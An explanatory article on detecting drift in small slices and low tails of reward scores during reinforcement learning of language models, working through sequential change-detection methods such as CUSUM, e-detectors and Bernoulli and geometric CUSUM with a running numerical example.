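# Detecting drift in small slices and tails of reward scores when each training step gives few samples

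## Reward scores, slices and tails during a training run

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers use it to teach mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The simplest measure of progress during a run is the average score at each step. That average can rise or hold steady while the model gets worse on a rare kind of prompt, or while its few worst answers get even worse. Statisticians have long studied how to detect such shifts in data that arrive over time, a subject called sequential change detection. The problem is hard in a training run mostly because a rare kind of prompt supplies only a handful of scores per step, and often none.

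### How one training step works

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes several answers to each. Each answer, or each whole episode if the task involves tools, is called a rollout. A judge model, a reward model or an automatic checker gives every rollout a numerical reward score. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring rollouts more likely, and the next step begins with the updated model.

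A training step with P prompts and G rollouts per prompt yields P × G scores, in the notation of *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Producing these scores takes a lot of compute. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that generating rollouts took 43.8% of the compute in its larger model's run, grading them took 12.7%, and parameter updates took the rest.

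Many current runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a simple version, in which the training signal is the rollout's score minus its group's average. If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their average is 0.7, so the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two get a signal of zero.

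Subtracting the group's average score from each rollout's score removes the overall level. If every rollout for a Hindi prompt scores 0.4 points lower than before, the differences within the group stay the same, so the update does nothing to correct the drop. The drop is visible only in the raw scores, before the subtraction.

It also matters whether the raw scores are logged before or after filtering. Xiaomi's system drops any group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, because such a group provides no training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, filters more strictly in its reasoning stage. It samples 1,024 prompts to train on 256, and keeps only groups whose average reward is above 0 and at most 0.8. If every score in a slice fell to zero, a log written after this filter would omit the slice instead of showing a row of zeros. The counts below assume that every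 score is logged.

### Slices, tails and the mean

A slice is a subset of prompts, such as those in one language or on one topic, tracked separately. The tail is the lowest-scoring few per cent of rollouts, in a slice or overall. The table gives invented scores for 100 rollouts at the start of a run and for two ways the run might go wrong.

| Average score of | Rollouts | Start of run | Later, if a slice falls | Later, if the tail falls |
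|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Hindi prompts | 10 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| The worst five rollouts | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| All rollouts | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the slice falls, the Hindi score halves, but a gain of 0.04 on each English rollout offsets the loss. When the tail falls, five bad answers become disastrous while the other 95 improve by just over 0.01 each. The bottom row stays the same in both cases. The row that reveals one failure also doesn't show the other, so someone who watches only slices can miss a falling tail, and vice versa.

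A tail can be measured in several ways. One is to fix a cut-off score and track the share of rollouts below it, which estimates the tail probability, the chance that a score falls below the cut-off. Another is to fix the share and track the score. The 5% quantile, for example, is the score that 5% of rollouts fall below. A third is to track the expected shortfall, the average score within the tail. Suppose the sixth-worst rollout in the table scores 0.45 both at the start and after the tail has fallen. Then the 5% quantile stays at 0.45 and the tail probability for a cut-off of 0.45 stays at 5%, but the expected shortfall drops from 0.30 to 0.05. A test can therefore detect only damage that changes the measure it uses.

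Falls of this kind happen in real runs. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) tested a model in English and eight Indian languages before and after a reinforcement learning run. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 36.07 points. On XQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, its score rose by 11.71 points in the English version and fell by 19.32 in the Indic version. The Indic score fell mainly because the model had started replying in English, which it did for 8.7% of the Indic questions before the run and 91.7% after.

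The reward scores of that run probably would not have triggered an alarm, though, because none of its four training tasks rewarded answering in the language of the question. In early rollouts, answers in Latin script even scored 0.168 higher on average than answers in Indic script to the same prompts. Whatever statistical method it uses, a monitor of reward scores can detect a decline only in something the scorer measures.

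Slices can also move in opposite directions within one domain. *MaD-RL* (2026), a study of training that steers how often a model gives each kind of answer, reports accuracy on held-out programming problems by the language of the solution. Accuracy in Go rose from 0.151 to between 0.165 and 0.210, depending on the training set-up, while accuracy in C++ fell from 0.465 to between 0.352 and 0.438. Because the model picks the language itself, accuracy in a language may rise because the model has begun to use it only for easy problems. Slices defined by the prompt, as all slices here are, mostly avoid this problem if the mix of prompts inside them stays the same. Even with twelve runs pooled for each figure, the study reports no category with fewer than 30 completions, which suggests how quickly samples become scarce when results are split into categories.

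### Why checking after every step calls for a sequential test

Suppose that after each step an engineer compares the Hindi scores gathered so far with their starting level, and raises an alarm whenever an ordinary significance test gives a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.) With a single look, the rule gives a false alarm one time in twenty, but the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated looks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper on when to end a medical trial, gives the false positive rate for repeated 5% tests on accumulating data as 19% after 10 looks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The rate for a training run with 500 looks would fall between the last two figures.

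A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 37.6% after 100 looks. The figure approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, with most common tests, a person who keeps looking will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

The tests described so far use the whole record up to the current step, so successive tests share most of their data. Testing each step's new scores separately also produces false alarms, 25 on average over 500 tests at the 5% level. The engineer could instead test once, after step 500, which keeps the false alarm rate at 5% but can detect drift only after training is over.

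A sequential test is a rule for raising an alarm that limits the chance of a false positive across all looks combined. It requires stronger evidence at any one look than an ordinary test does. In the simulation with 37.6% false positives, the rate for the sequential methods stayed between 1.8% and 2.2%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar comparison on simulated surveys, with a look after every ten respondents from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the sequential test kept the rate below 5%. Sequential tests are somewhat less sensitive than a single test on the same amount of data.

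The theory describes the problem as follows. Scores come from one distribution up to some unknown moment, the change point, and from a different distribution afterwards. A test reads the scores in order and signals at some point, or never. (Damage in a training run may well build up gradually, but a sudden change is the simplest case, and the standard definitions start from it.)

The false alarm probability is the chance that the test signals at least once in a run where nothing has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) defines it over an endless run, which is stricter than a run of 500 steps requires. Much of the literature instead uses the average run length, the expected number of samples before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step, a test with an average run length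 of 500 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-step run. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average run length of nearly 10,000 steps.

Detection delay is the number of samples or steps between a change and the alarm. Reducing it tends to raise the false alarm rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this tradeoff on a simulated series whose mean shifts after 500 observations by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to see by eye. With an alarm threshold of 2, a running sum of evidence raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would be crossed sooner after the shift, but it is also crossed at observation 112, which is a false alarm. The 60-observation delay comes from a single, fairly lucky series, and the average delay for so small a shift is much longer.

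Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size within a given time. For a training run, it is often more useful than average delay because the run ends. A test with an average delay of 700 steps will miss many changes in a 500-step run. Saha and Ramdas want to limit false alarms over an endless run without knowing beforehand what normal scores look like. Under these conditions, the average delay is infinite because some changes never trigger the alarm, so they instead give a time within which the alarm will occur with high probability.

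### The running example

The running example is an invented training run of 500 steps. Each step draws 16 prompts at random, and the model writes 16 rollouts for each. Scores lie between 0 and 1. The slice of interest is Hindi prompts, which make up 1% of all prompts, a smaller share than in the table above. The cut-off for the Hindi tail is the score that 5% of Hindi rollouts fall below when there is no drift.

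| | Average per step | In 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16 | 8,000 |
| Rollouts | 256 | 128,000 |
| Worst 5% of all rollouts | 12.8 | 6,400 |
| Prompts in the slice | 0.16 | 80 |
| Rollouts in the slice | 2.56 | 1,280 |
| Worst 5% of the slice | 0.128 | 64 |

The overall average is almost useless for watching this slice. If the average Hindi score drops by 0.36, as it did in the invented scores, the average over all rollouts falls by only 0.0036. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 256 of them varies by about 0.0125 from step to step through chance alone, more than three times that fall.

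The slice averages 2.56 rollouts per step, but rollouts come in groups of 16, so a step contains either no Hindi scores or at least 16. The chance of none is 0.99 to the power 16, about 85%, so only about 74 of the 500 steps contain any Hindi scores. Hindi prompts are more than six steps apart on average. The expected total is 80 prompts, or 1,280 rollouts, but anything from about 63 to 97 prompts would be unremarkable. Sixteen answers to one prompt also give less information than answers to 16 different prompts would. The slice collects 30 rollouts, the reporting floor in *MaD-RL*, within about 12 steps, but they would come from only two prompts.

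The tail of the slice has even fewer samples. Its 64 rollouts average about one every eight steps, and they are not evenly spaced, since one hard prompt may account for several.

Published runs of this size are easy to find. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each by default, and reports over 19.3 million rollouts in 75,399 steps, or about 256 a step. Agnihotri and Kapoor also reach 256, with 32 prompts and 8 rollouts each, and logged 25,600 samples in 100 steps. For run length, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) trained its smallest model for 1,000 steps and its larger ones for 500.

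Large developers work with far bigger batches, so each slice gets proportionally more samples per step. *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. A 1% slice of that batch would contain about 250 rollouts, as many as the running example's whole batch. The smallest task families Xiaomi lists are context following at 3% and cyber security at 4%, which supply roughly 750 and 1,000 rollouts per step.

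The totals for a whole run don't necessarily grow in the same way, because runs with large batches can be short. In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air*, each step used 128 prompts at first and 64 later, with 64 rollouts per prompt, and the developers kept the model from step 33. By then the run had produced about 229,000 rollouts, nearly twice as many as the running example, but from only 3,584 prompts. A 1% slice would have contained about 36 prompts, fewer than half of the 80 in the example.

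Li and colleagues give a reason to expect such short runs. They varied the batch from 512 to 32,768 responses and adjusted the learning rate to match. With batches of up to 8,192, the runs followed nearly the same learning curve when plotted against the total number of responses. In that range, a bigger batch mainly reduces the number of updates needed for the same amount of learning. A monitor therefore gets more scores per step, but about the same total by the time the model reaches a given level of performance.

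## How much evidence any sequential test needs

A sequential test adds up evidence until the total passes a threshold, so the wait for an alarm depends on how much evidence a typical score adds and how high the threshold is. For the Hindi slice, which has about 1,280 scores in 500 steps, we can calculate both in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Adding up evidence score by score

Suppose Hindi scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a change lowers the average to 0.60, a drop of half a standard deviation, without altering the spread. If f0 is the probability density of scores before the change and f1 is the density after it, then f1(x)/f0(x) is how many times as likely a score x is after the change as before. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, measured in nats. It is positive for scores that fit the lower average better and negative for scores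 that fit the original average better. For several independent scores, the total log-likelihood ratio is the sum of the individual ones.

For normally distributed scores the formula is short. (Real scores stop at 0 and 1, so the normal distribution is a simplification.) If z is the distance of a score from the old average in standard deviations, and d is the size of the drop in the same unit, then

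log-likelihood ratio = −d × z − d²/2.

With d = 0.5, a score of 0.65 has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, and any lower score is evidence of a drop. The average log-likelihood ratio after the change is the information per sample, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f1 and f0. Here it equals d²/2, or 0.125 nats. Before the change, the average is −0.125 nats.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence and resets it to zero whenever it is negative, before adding the next score's evidence. Without the resets, the total would be about −80 nats after 640 normal scores, and if scores dropped halfway through the run, it would take the other half to return to zero. Four invented scores illustrate the rule.

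| Score | Evidence (nats) | Running sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | −0.625 | −0.25, reset to 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | +0.875 | 1.0 |

Before any reset, the running sum equals the largest total of any stretch of scores ending at the current one. CUSUM therefore checks every possible change point and keeps the one with the strongest evidence, using one addition per score.

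The engineer has to choose d, the drop in standard deviations that the CUSUM is set to detect, in advance. If the true drop is e standard deviations, the average evidence per score is d × e − d²/2, which is zero when e is half of d. A CUSUM set for a drop of 0.5 standard deviations therefore accumulates no evidence, on average, from a drop of 0.25.

### Where the threshold comes from

If nothing changes, each score's ratio f1(x)/f0(x) has an expected value of 1, because averaging f1/f0 over f0 gives the total area under f1. The product of these ratios from any one starting point onward therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that this product ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c, so the chance that it ever reaches N/α is at most α/N.

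A run with N scores has N possible starting points. The chance that any of the N products reaches N/α is at most N times α/N, which is α. A CUSUM uses the logarithms of these products, so an evidence threshold of ln(N/α) keeps its false alarm probability at or below α. For 1,280 scores and a false alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is ln(25,600), or 10.15 nats. Of these, 3.00 nats come from the 5% and 7.15 from not knowing when the change happens.

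The number of Hindi scores in a run is random, but this has little effect on the threshold, which grows only with the logarithm of that number. If 97 Hindi prompts turned up instead of 80, the correct threshold would be 10.34 nats. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) applies the same two steps to a run of unknown length. Its threshold rises slowly as scores arrive, and with one reasonable setting it reaches 13.2 nats at the 1,280th score.

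The guarantee is conservative because neighbouring starting points share nearly all their scores, so the sum over starting points counts the same false alarm many times. For normal scores and a drop of half a standard deviation, the actual false alarm probability at 10.15 nats is about 0.4%, and a threshold near 7.5 nats would raise it to 5%. An engineer can find the lower threshold by simulating runs without drift, if the simulated scores resemble real ones. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, warn that even a valid threshold is hard to compute without a known, stable starting distribution or a large stock of past data. The figures below use 10.15 nats except where simulation is mentioned.

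### The smallest drop the run can reveal

After a drop of half a standard deviation, the running sum rises by an average of 0.125 nats per score. It reaches 10.15 nats after about 81 scores, or 32 steps for this slice. Halving the drop quadruples the wait, because the information per score grows with the square of the drop.

| Drop in standard deviations | Drop in score | Information per sample (nats) | Scores needed | Steps needed |
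|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 81 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 325 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 2,030 | 793 |

The run ends long before a drop of 0.1 standard deviations produces enough evidence. The smallest drop detectable with n scores is √(2 × 10.15/n) standard deviations. For a drop present from the first step, n is 1,280 and this minimum is about 0.13 standard deviations, or 0.025 points of score. It rises to 0.18 standard deviations if the drop begins halfway through the run, and to 0.40 if it begins with 50 steps left.

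At these sizes the average evidence barely reaches the threshold by the last step, so the chance of an alarm is little better than even. After n scores, the summed evidence varies around its average with a standard deviation of d × √n. For at least an 80% chance of an alarm, the drop must be about 0.15 if it begins at the start and 0.21 if it begins halfway through. At the same 80% chance, a drop of 0.5 needs 118 scores instead of 81.

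If the normal average was known, a single test at step 500 could detect a drop of 0.07 with the same power and 5% false alarm probability. Checking after every score roughly doubles the minimum detectable shift. Some of that increase comes from the conservative threshold. Setting the threshold by simulation would lower the sequential figures by about 30%.

All these numbers are calculated as if the 1,280 scores were independent, but the scores of 16 answers to the same prompt are not. The invented Hindi fall of 0.36 points is 1.8 standard deviations, so seven independent scores would be enough to detect it. Because each prompt gives 16 scores, one unusually hard prompt could produce seven scores that low without any drift.

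### Limits on the delay of any test

Replacing CUSUM with another test would not shorten the delay much. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, as the average run length grows, the worst-case average delay of any test is at least the logarithm of the average run length divided by the information per sample. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay when both distributions are known. A 5% chance of a false alarm in 1,280 scores corresponds to an average run length of about 25,000 scores, whose logarithm is 10.1. Lorden's limit for a drop of 0.5 is therefore 81 scores, which equals the first-order delay of the CUSUM above.

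Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a more general version in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. In their proof, the logarithm arises as follows. They divide the run into blocks of k scores. If the average run length is γ, then in at least one block the chance of a false alarm, given no earlier alarm, is at most k/γ. If the change happens at the start of that block, the evidence in the k changed scores is rarely much more than kI, where I is the information per sample, so the change can multiply the chance of an alarm in the block by at most about e^(kI). That chance is then at most about (k/γ)e^(kI), which stays close to zero until k is nearly ln(γ)/I.

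Their version also covers cases where the distribution before the change is only partly known, for example when its mean is at least 0.70 but its shape is unknown. The information per sample is then the divergence between the changed distribution and the permitted pre-change distribution that is hardest to tell apart from it. For bounded scores and a one-sided change in the mean, they construct a test whose delay approaches the limit.

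Huang and Veeravalli derive a lower bound on latency in a finite run, while Lorden's limit applies to the average delay over an endless one. They define latency as the number of samples within which a test detects a change with a stated probability, wherever in the run the change occurs, provided enough samples remain before the end. To first order, the latency of any test is at least ln(N/α)/K, where K is the logarithm of the expected value of f1/f0 under the changed distribution. For a normal shift in the mean, K equals d², twice the usual divergence. The lower bound for a drop of 0.5 is therefore 10.15/0.25, or about 41 scores.

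K is larger because of the method of proof. Huang and Veeravalli bound the likelihood ratio through its expected value, which a few extreme outcomes inflate, whereas Ram and Ramdas use the typical amount of evidence. A later lower bound by Saha and Ramdas, for tests that limit false alarms over an endless run, divides by the ordinary divergence. The proof is therefore probably loose by a factor of two, and no test is likely to achieve a delay of 41 in long runs with a correspondingly high threshold.

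Both limits are asymptotic, and at this scale they overstate the delay needed. The CUSUM with the simulated threshold of 7.5 nats has an average run length of about 25,000 scores and an average delay just under 60, well below Lorden's minimum of 81. Lorden's limit omits terms that become negligible only when the threshold is very high. The finite-run floor also omits such a term, the logarithm of the delay, and including it would lower the floor from 41 to below 30. Huang and Veeravalli also judge their floor loose after comparing it with simulations.

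The limits are still a good guide to what drives the delay. A smaller drop lengthens it much more than a stricter false alarm requirement does. At a drop of 0.5, cutting the false alarm probability from 5% to 0.5% raises the evidence needed by 2.3 nats, or 18 scores. Halving the drop to 0.25 instead adds more than 240 scores.

### The price of a guarantee when both averages are unknown

CUSUM requires knowing the average score before and after the change, while the generalised likelihood ratio test estimates both. After each new score, the test splits the record in two at every possible point, fits an average to each part, and measures how much better two averages fit than one. Huang and Veeravalli prove a guarantee for this test when the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known spread.

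Its published constants put the threshold at 61.4 nats for the running example. For a drop of 0.5 standard deviations, the guarantee requires about 3,900 normal scores before the change and allows up to 3,900 more before the alarm, but the whole run has only 1,280 scores. Even if the change comes exactly halfway through the run, the guarantee covers only drops of about 1.24 standard deviations or more.

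The gap between 81 and 3,900 scores is a factor of about 48, which splits as follows.

| Source of the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 61.4 nats instead of 10.15 | 6 |
| Old average estimated from only as many scores as the new one | 2 |
| Safety margin for random error in the proof | 4 |

Most of this comes from the method of proof. The threshold is high partly because the proof handles the two estimated averages separately and requires each to stay within its own error limit at every possible moment. The safety margin comes from a step that reduces the probability of missing a change to about e^−61, although a one-in-five chance might be acceptable in monitoring. In Huang and Veeravalli's own simulations, with a shift of one standard deviation, delays were far below the guaranteed figure, which suggests that a tighter bound may exist.

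Estimating the old average does increase the number of new scores needed, but by much less. If m normal scores precede the change and n follow it, comparing the two groups is about as informative as comparing m × n/(m + n) new scores with a known average. With 640 normal scores, detecting a drop of 0.5 takes 93 new scores instead of 81, if the threshold stays the same. With only 100 normal scores, it takes more than 400.

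Saha and Ramdas measured delays for a test that also requires neither average to be known. They simulated 500 normal scores followed by a shift, with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000.

| Shift in standard deviations | First-order limit | Measured average delay | Delay of an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The measured delays exceed the limit by 25% to 50%, far less than a factor of 48. But detection is easier in the simulation than in a training run, because the simulated shifts are large and the Hindi slice would need 195 steps to supply 500 scores.

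### E-detectors: evidence without a model of the scores

Much of the analysis so far assumes a normal distribution, which reward scores rarely follow. An e-process measures evidence without that assumption. It is a nonnegative running quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed. A product of likelihood ratios is one example.

Another example is a bet on low scores, where scores lie between 0 and 1 and should average at least 0.70. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each score x by 1 + λ × (0.70 − x), where λ sets the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 3.3. With λ = 2, a score of 0.30 multiplies the stake by 1.8 and a score of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.6. If the true average is 0.70 or more, the multiplier is at most 1 on average, whatever the distribution of scores. A stake that has grown to 1,000 is therefore strong evidence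 that the average has fallen below 0.70.

A single e-process tests for a change from one starting point. Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every sample, either add them all up or take the largest, and call the result an e-detector. While nothing changes, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of samples taken by then. If the alarm sounds when the e-detector reaches b, its value is then at least b, so the expected number of samples before a false alarm is also at least b.

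A long average run length does not by itself prevent false alarms in a training run of 500 steps. A rule that raises the alarm at the first score nine times out of ten, and otherwise waits for 250,000 scores, has an average run length of 25,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors cannot behave this way, because their chance of a false alarm within the first t samples is at most t/b. Setting b to N/α keeps the chance of a false alarm over N samples to at most α. For the Hindi slice, b is 25,600, whose logarithm is again 10.15 nats. The threshold derived from likelihood ratios therefore holds even without a model of the distribution.

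The scores also need not be independent or identically distributed. The bet above requires only that, while nothing is wrong, the next score has an expected value of at least 0.70 regardless of the earlier scores. Sixteen answers to one hard prompt violate this requirement, because after the first few low scores, the rest are likely to be low too. Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using each game's points difference and assuming little more than that it never exceeds 80. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their e-detector detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

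A test that doesn't assume normally distributed scores detects drift somewhat more slowly. When the average falls from 0.70 to 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best fixed bet gains about 0.1 nats per score, compared with 0.125 for the likelihood ratio. The expected wait rises from 81 scores to about 100. Ram and Ramdas show that, to first order, no test can have a shorter expected wait if it permits every distribution with an average of at least 0.70 before the drop.

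The number of samples a test needs depends on the spread of the scores as well as the size of the drop. Saha and Ramdas compared different kinds of scores whose average rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which mirrors a fall from 0.7 to 0.5. Pass-or-fail scores gave 0.087 nats of evidence per sample, and scores clustered around the average gave 0.485. To reach a threshold of 100,000, the bets needed a median of 153 samples with pass-or-fail scores and 28 with clustered scores. A test can therefore detect the same fall with about a fifth as many samples if the grader awards partial credit consistently instead of only passing or failing each answer.

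E-detectors also help when the size of the drop is unknown. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so an engineer can run one for each of ten candidate sizes and monitor their average. In the worst case only one of the ten grows, and raising an alarm then takes an extra ln(10), or 2.3 nats, of evidence. At 0.125 nats per score, this adds about 18 scores to the wait.

### Changes that are hard or impossible to detect

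More samples do not make every change detectable. If normal behaviour is defined as any distribution of scores with an average of at least 0.70, a change that doubles the number of disastrous answers but leaves the average at 0.72 still counts as normal. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) establishes exactly which changes can be detected when scores are independent.

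A single test can detect every change of interest, with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, if and only if a suitable list of events exists. Each event describes a finite block of samples, such as "the average of 50 scores is below 0.65". For each changed distribution, the list must contain an event that is more probable under that distribution than under any normal one. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered. The result assumes the same limit on early false alarms that e-detectors satisfy, and fails without it.

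The condition holds when the average of bounded scores falls. If the average drops from at least 0.70 to 0.60, a large enough block of scores will average below 0.65 far more often than it would under any distribution that counts as normal. A single e-detector can approach the best possible delay for all such falls. If the scores' distribution changes shape but keeps the same average, no event qualifies until the engineer narrows the definition of normal, for example by also specifying how often scores may fall below a cut-off.

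Very early changes are also hard to detect when the normal level is unknown. If Hindi scores drop after the first few prompts, the record looks almost the same as if they had been low all along. A test that rarely raises a false alarm when scores are low throughout will therefore rarely detect the early drop. Saha and Ramdas prove a bound for tests whose chance of ever raising a false alarm, over an endless run, is at most α at every possible normal level. If the change comes after t samples, the chance that such a test ever detects it is at most (t × I + ln 2)/ln(1/α), where I is the divergence of the old distribution from the new.

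With a 5% false alarm probability, a test has at most a 44% chance of detecting a drop of 0.5 standard deviations that occurs after only five scores, however long the run continues. For a drop of 0.1 standard deviations after 100 Hindi scores, or about 39 steps, the limit is 40%. Scores that the engineer collects from the starting model before training also count as scores before the drop, so measuring a baseline in advance removes much of the problem.

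How quickly a test can detect a late change depends on its false alarm guarantee. CUSUM with a fixed threshold detects a change at the 1,000th score as quickly as one at the 10th, but over an endless run it eventually raises a false alarm. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 5%, a test must become stricter as time passes. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that the detection delay must then grow at least logarithmically with the time of the change, even when the distributions before and after the change are known.

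Badly chosen bets make the detection delay grow much faster with the number of normal scores before a shift. An older betting test in the comparison loses part of its stake while nothing is wrong and has to win it back after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation, its median delay rose from 24 scores when the shift was present from the start to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal scores. The new test divides its initial stake among all possible starting times and bets each share only from its starting time onward. After 4,000 normal scores, it detected 90% of the shifts within 72 scores, while the older test needed 245.

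Because the shares must add up to 1 over an endless run, later starting times get smaller ones. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the share adds 4.7 nats to the evidence threshold for a change after ten scores and 10.6 nats for a change after 640. If the length of the training run is known, its 1,280 starting times can have equal shares. Each share then adds 7.15 nats, which is the ln(N) in the threshold ln(N/α). For a drop of 0.5 standard deviations halfway through the run, equal shares shorten the detection delay by about 27 scores, or 11 steps.

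## Counting bad scores in a rare slice

When the scores of a few answers drop sharply and the rest stay the same, the average hardly moves, so a test on the average is slow to detect the change. An engineer can instead fix a cut-off before the run and record each score only as bad (below the cut-off) or good. The test then checks whether the share of bad scores, called the tail probability, has risen.

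Maternity hospitals do this with the Apgar score, a rating from 0 to 10 of a newborn's condition. The Health Research Authority's *Monitoring rare events* describes a study that counts full-term babies who score below 7 five minutes after birth. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a CUSUM on low Apgar scores, which had a normal rate of 0.44%. The CUSUM detected a rise during a year with 27 low scores, ten more than expected.

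### A CUSUM for yes-or-no scores

Suppose that a share p0 of scores is normally bad and that the engineer wants to detect a rise to p1. The Bernoulli CUSUM, named after the distribution of a single yes-or-no outcome, changes its running sum after each score as follows:

- a bad score adds ln(p1/p0);
- a good score adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative.

The reset to zero and the alarm threshold of 10.15 nats stay the same as before.

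For a rise in the share of bad scores from 1% to 5%, each bad score adds 1.61 nats and each good one subtracts 0.041. After the rise, 20 scores contain one bad and 19 good ones on average, for a net gain of 0.83 nats, or 0.041 per score. The table compares this with a rise from 5% to 10%, based on the cut-off chosen for the Hindi slice in the running example.

| | 1% to 5% | 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
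| Evidence from a bad score (nats) | +1.61 | +0.69 |
| Evidence from a good score (nats) | −0.041 | −0.054 |
| Fewest bad scores that can raise an alarm | 7 | 15 |
| Average evidence per score after the rise (nats) | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Expected scores needed | 246 | 491 |
| Expected steps needed | 96 | 192 |
| Scores for an 80% chance of an alarm | about 390 | about 740 |

Starting from zero, seven bad scores can raise an alarm in the first case only if at most 27 good scores fall between them. In the second case, fifteen can raise one only if at most four good scores fall between them. An alarm usually takes more bad scores, about 12 in the first case and 49 in the second.

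If the share of bad Hindi scores doubles from 5% to 10% halfway through the run, the remaining 640 scores give about a 70% chance of an alarm. For a roughly even chance of detection, the share must rise from 5% to at least 8% if the rise is present from the first step, or to at least 9.3% if it begins halfway.

The threshold of 10.15 nats is even more conservative for counts than for averages, because each score provides so little evidence. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* (Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues) includes a chart for detecting a rise from 1% to 2.5%. Its threshold is only 4.9 when converted to nats, yet it averages about 29,000 items between false alarms, or about a 4% chance of a false alarm in 1,280 scores. A rise of this size adds an average of 0.008 nats per score, so lowering the threshold from 10.15 to 4.9 cuts the expected wait from about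 1,270 scores to about 610.

The tables in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) suggest a similar reduction in waiting time for the two cases above. At the running example's false alarm rate, the waits would be about 130 and 240 scores instead of 246 and 491. These figures are approximate because Bourke recommends the tables only for normal rates up to about 0.5%.

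All these waits assume that the scores are independent. If the cut-off is set so that 1% of scores normally fall below it, one hard prompt with seven bad answers out of 16 adds 10.9 nats, which is enough to raise the alarm. Statisticians call such excess variation overdispersion, and Woodall warns in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that it can greatly increase the number of false alarms. If the 16 answers to each prompt were always all good or all bad, detecting a rise in bad answers from 1% to 5% would take about 246 prompts, three times as many as the Hindi slice gets in the whole run.

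### Measuring the gaps between bad scores

Every good score subtracts the same amount, so an engineer can also wait for the next bad score and update the sum once, using only the length of the gap. If the next bad score is the Y-th score after the previous one, then for a rise from 1% to 5% the change in the sum is

0.041 × (40 − Y) nats.

A gap of 40 scores leaves the sum unchanged. A gap of 100 scores, the normal average, subtracts about 2.5 nats, and a gap of 20, the average after the rise, adds about 0.8. This version is called the geometric CUSUM because the gaps follow a geometric distribution.

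Chang and Gan proved in 2001 that the two versions raise the alarm at the same score if their thresholds and starting values match. They still concluded that the geometric version was more sensitive. In one of their later comparisons, it needed 1,018 items on average to detect a rise in a very rare defect, against 1,514 for the Bernoulli version. Saccucci and colleagues traced the difference to the starting values. A geometric CUSUM that starts at zero matches a Bernoulli CUSUM that has just recorded a bad item, so Chang and Gan had given the geometric version a head start.

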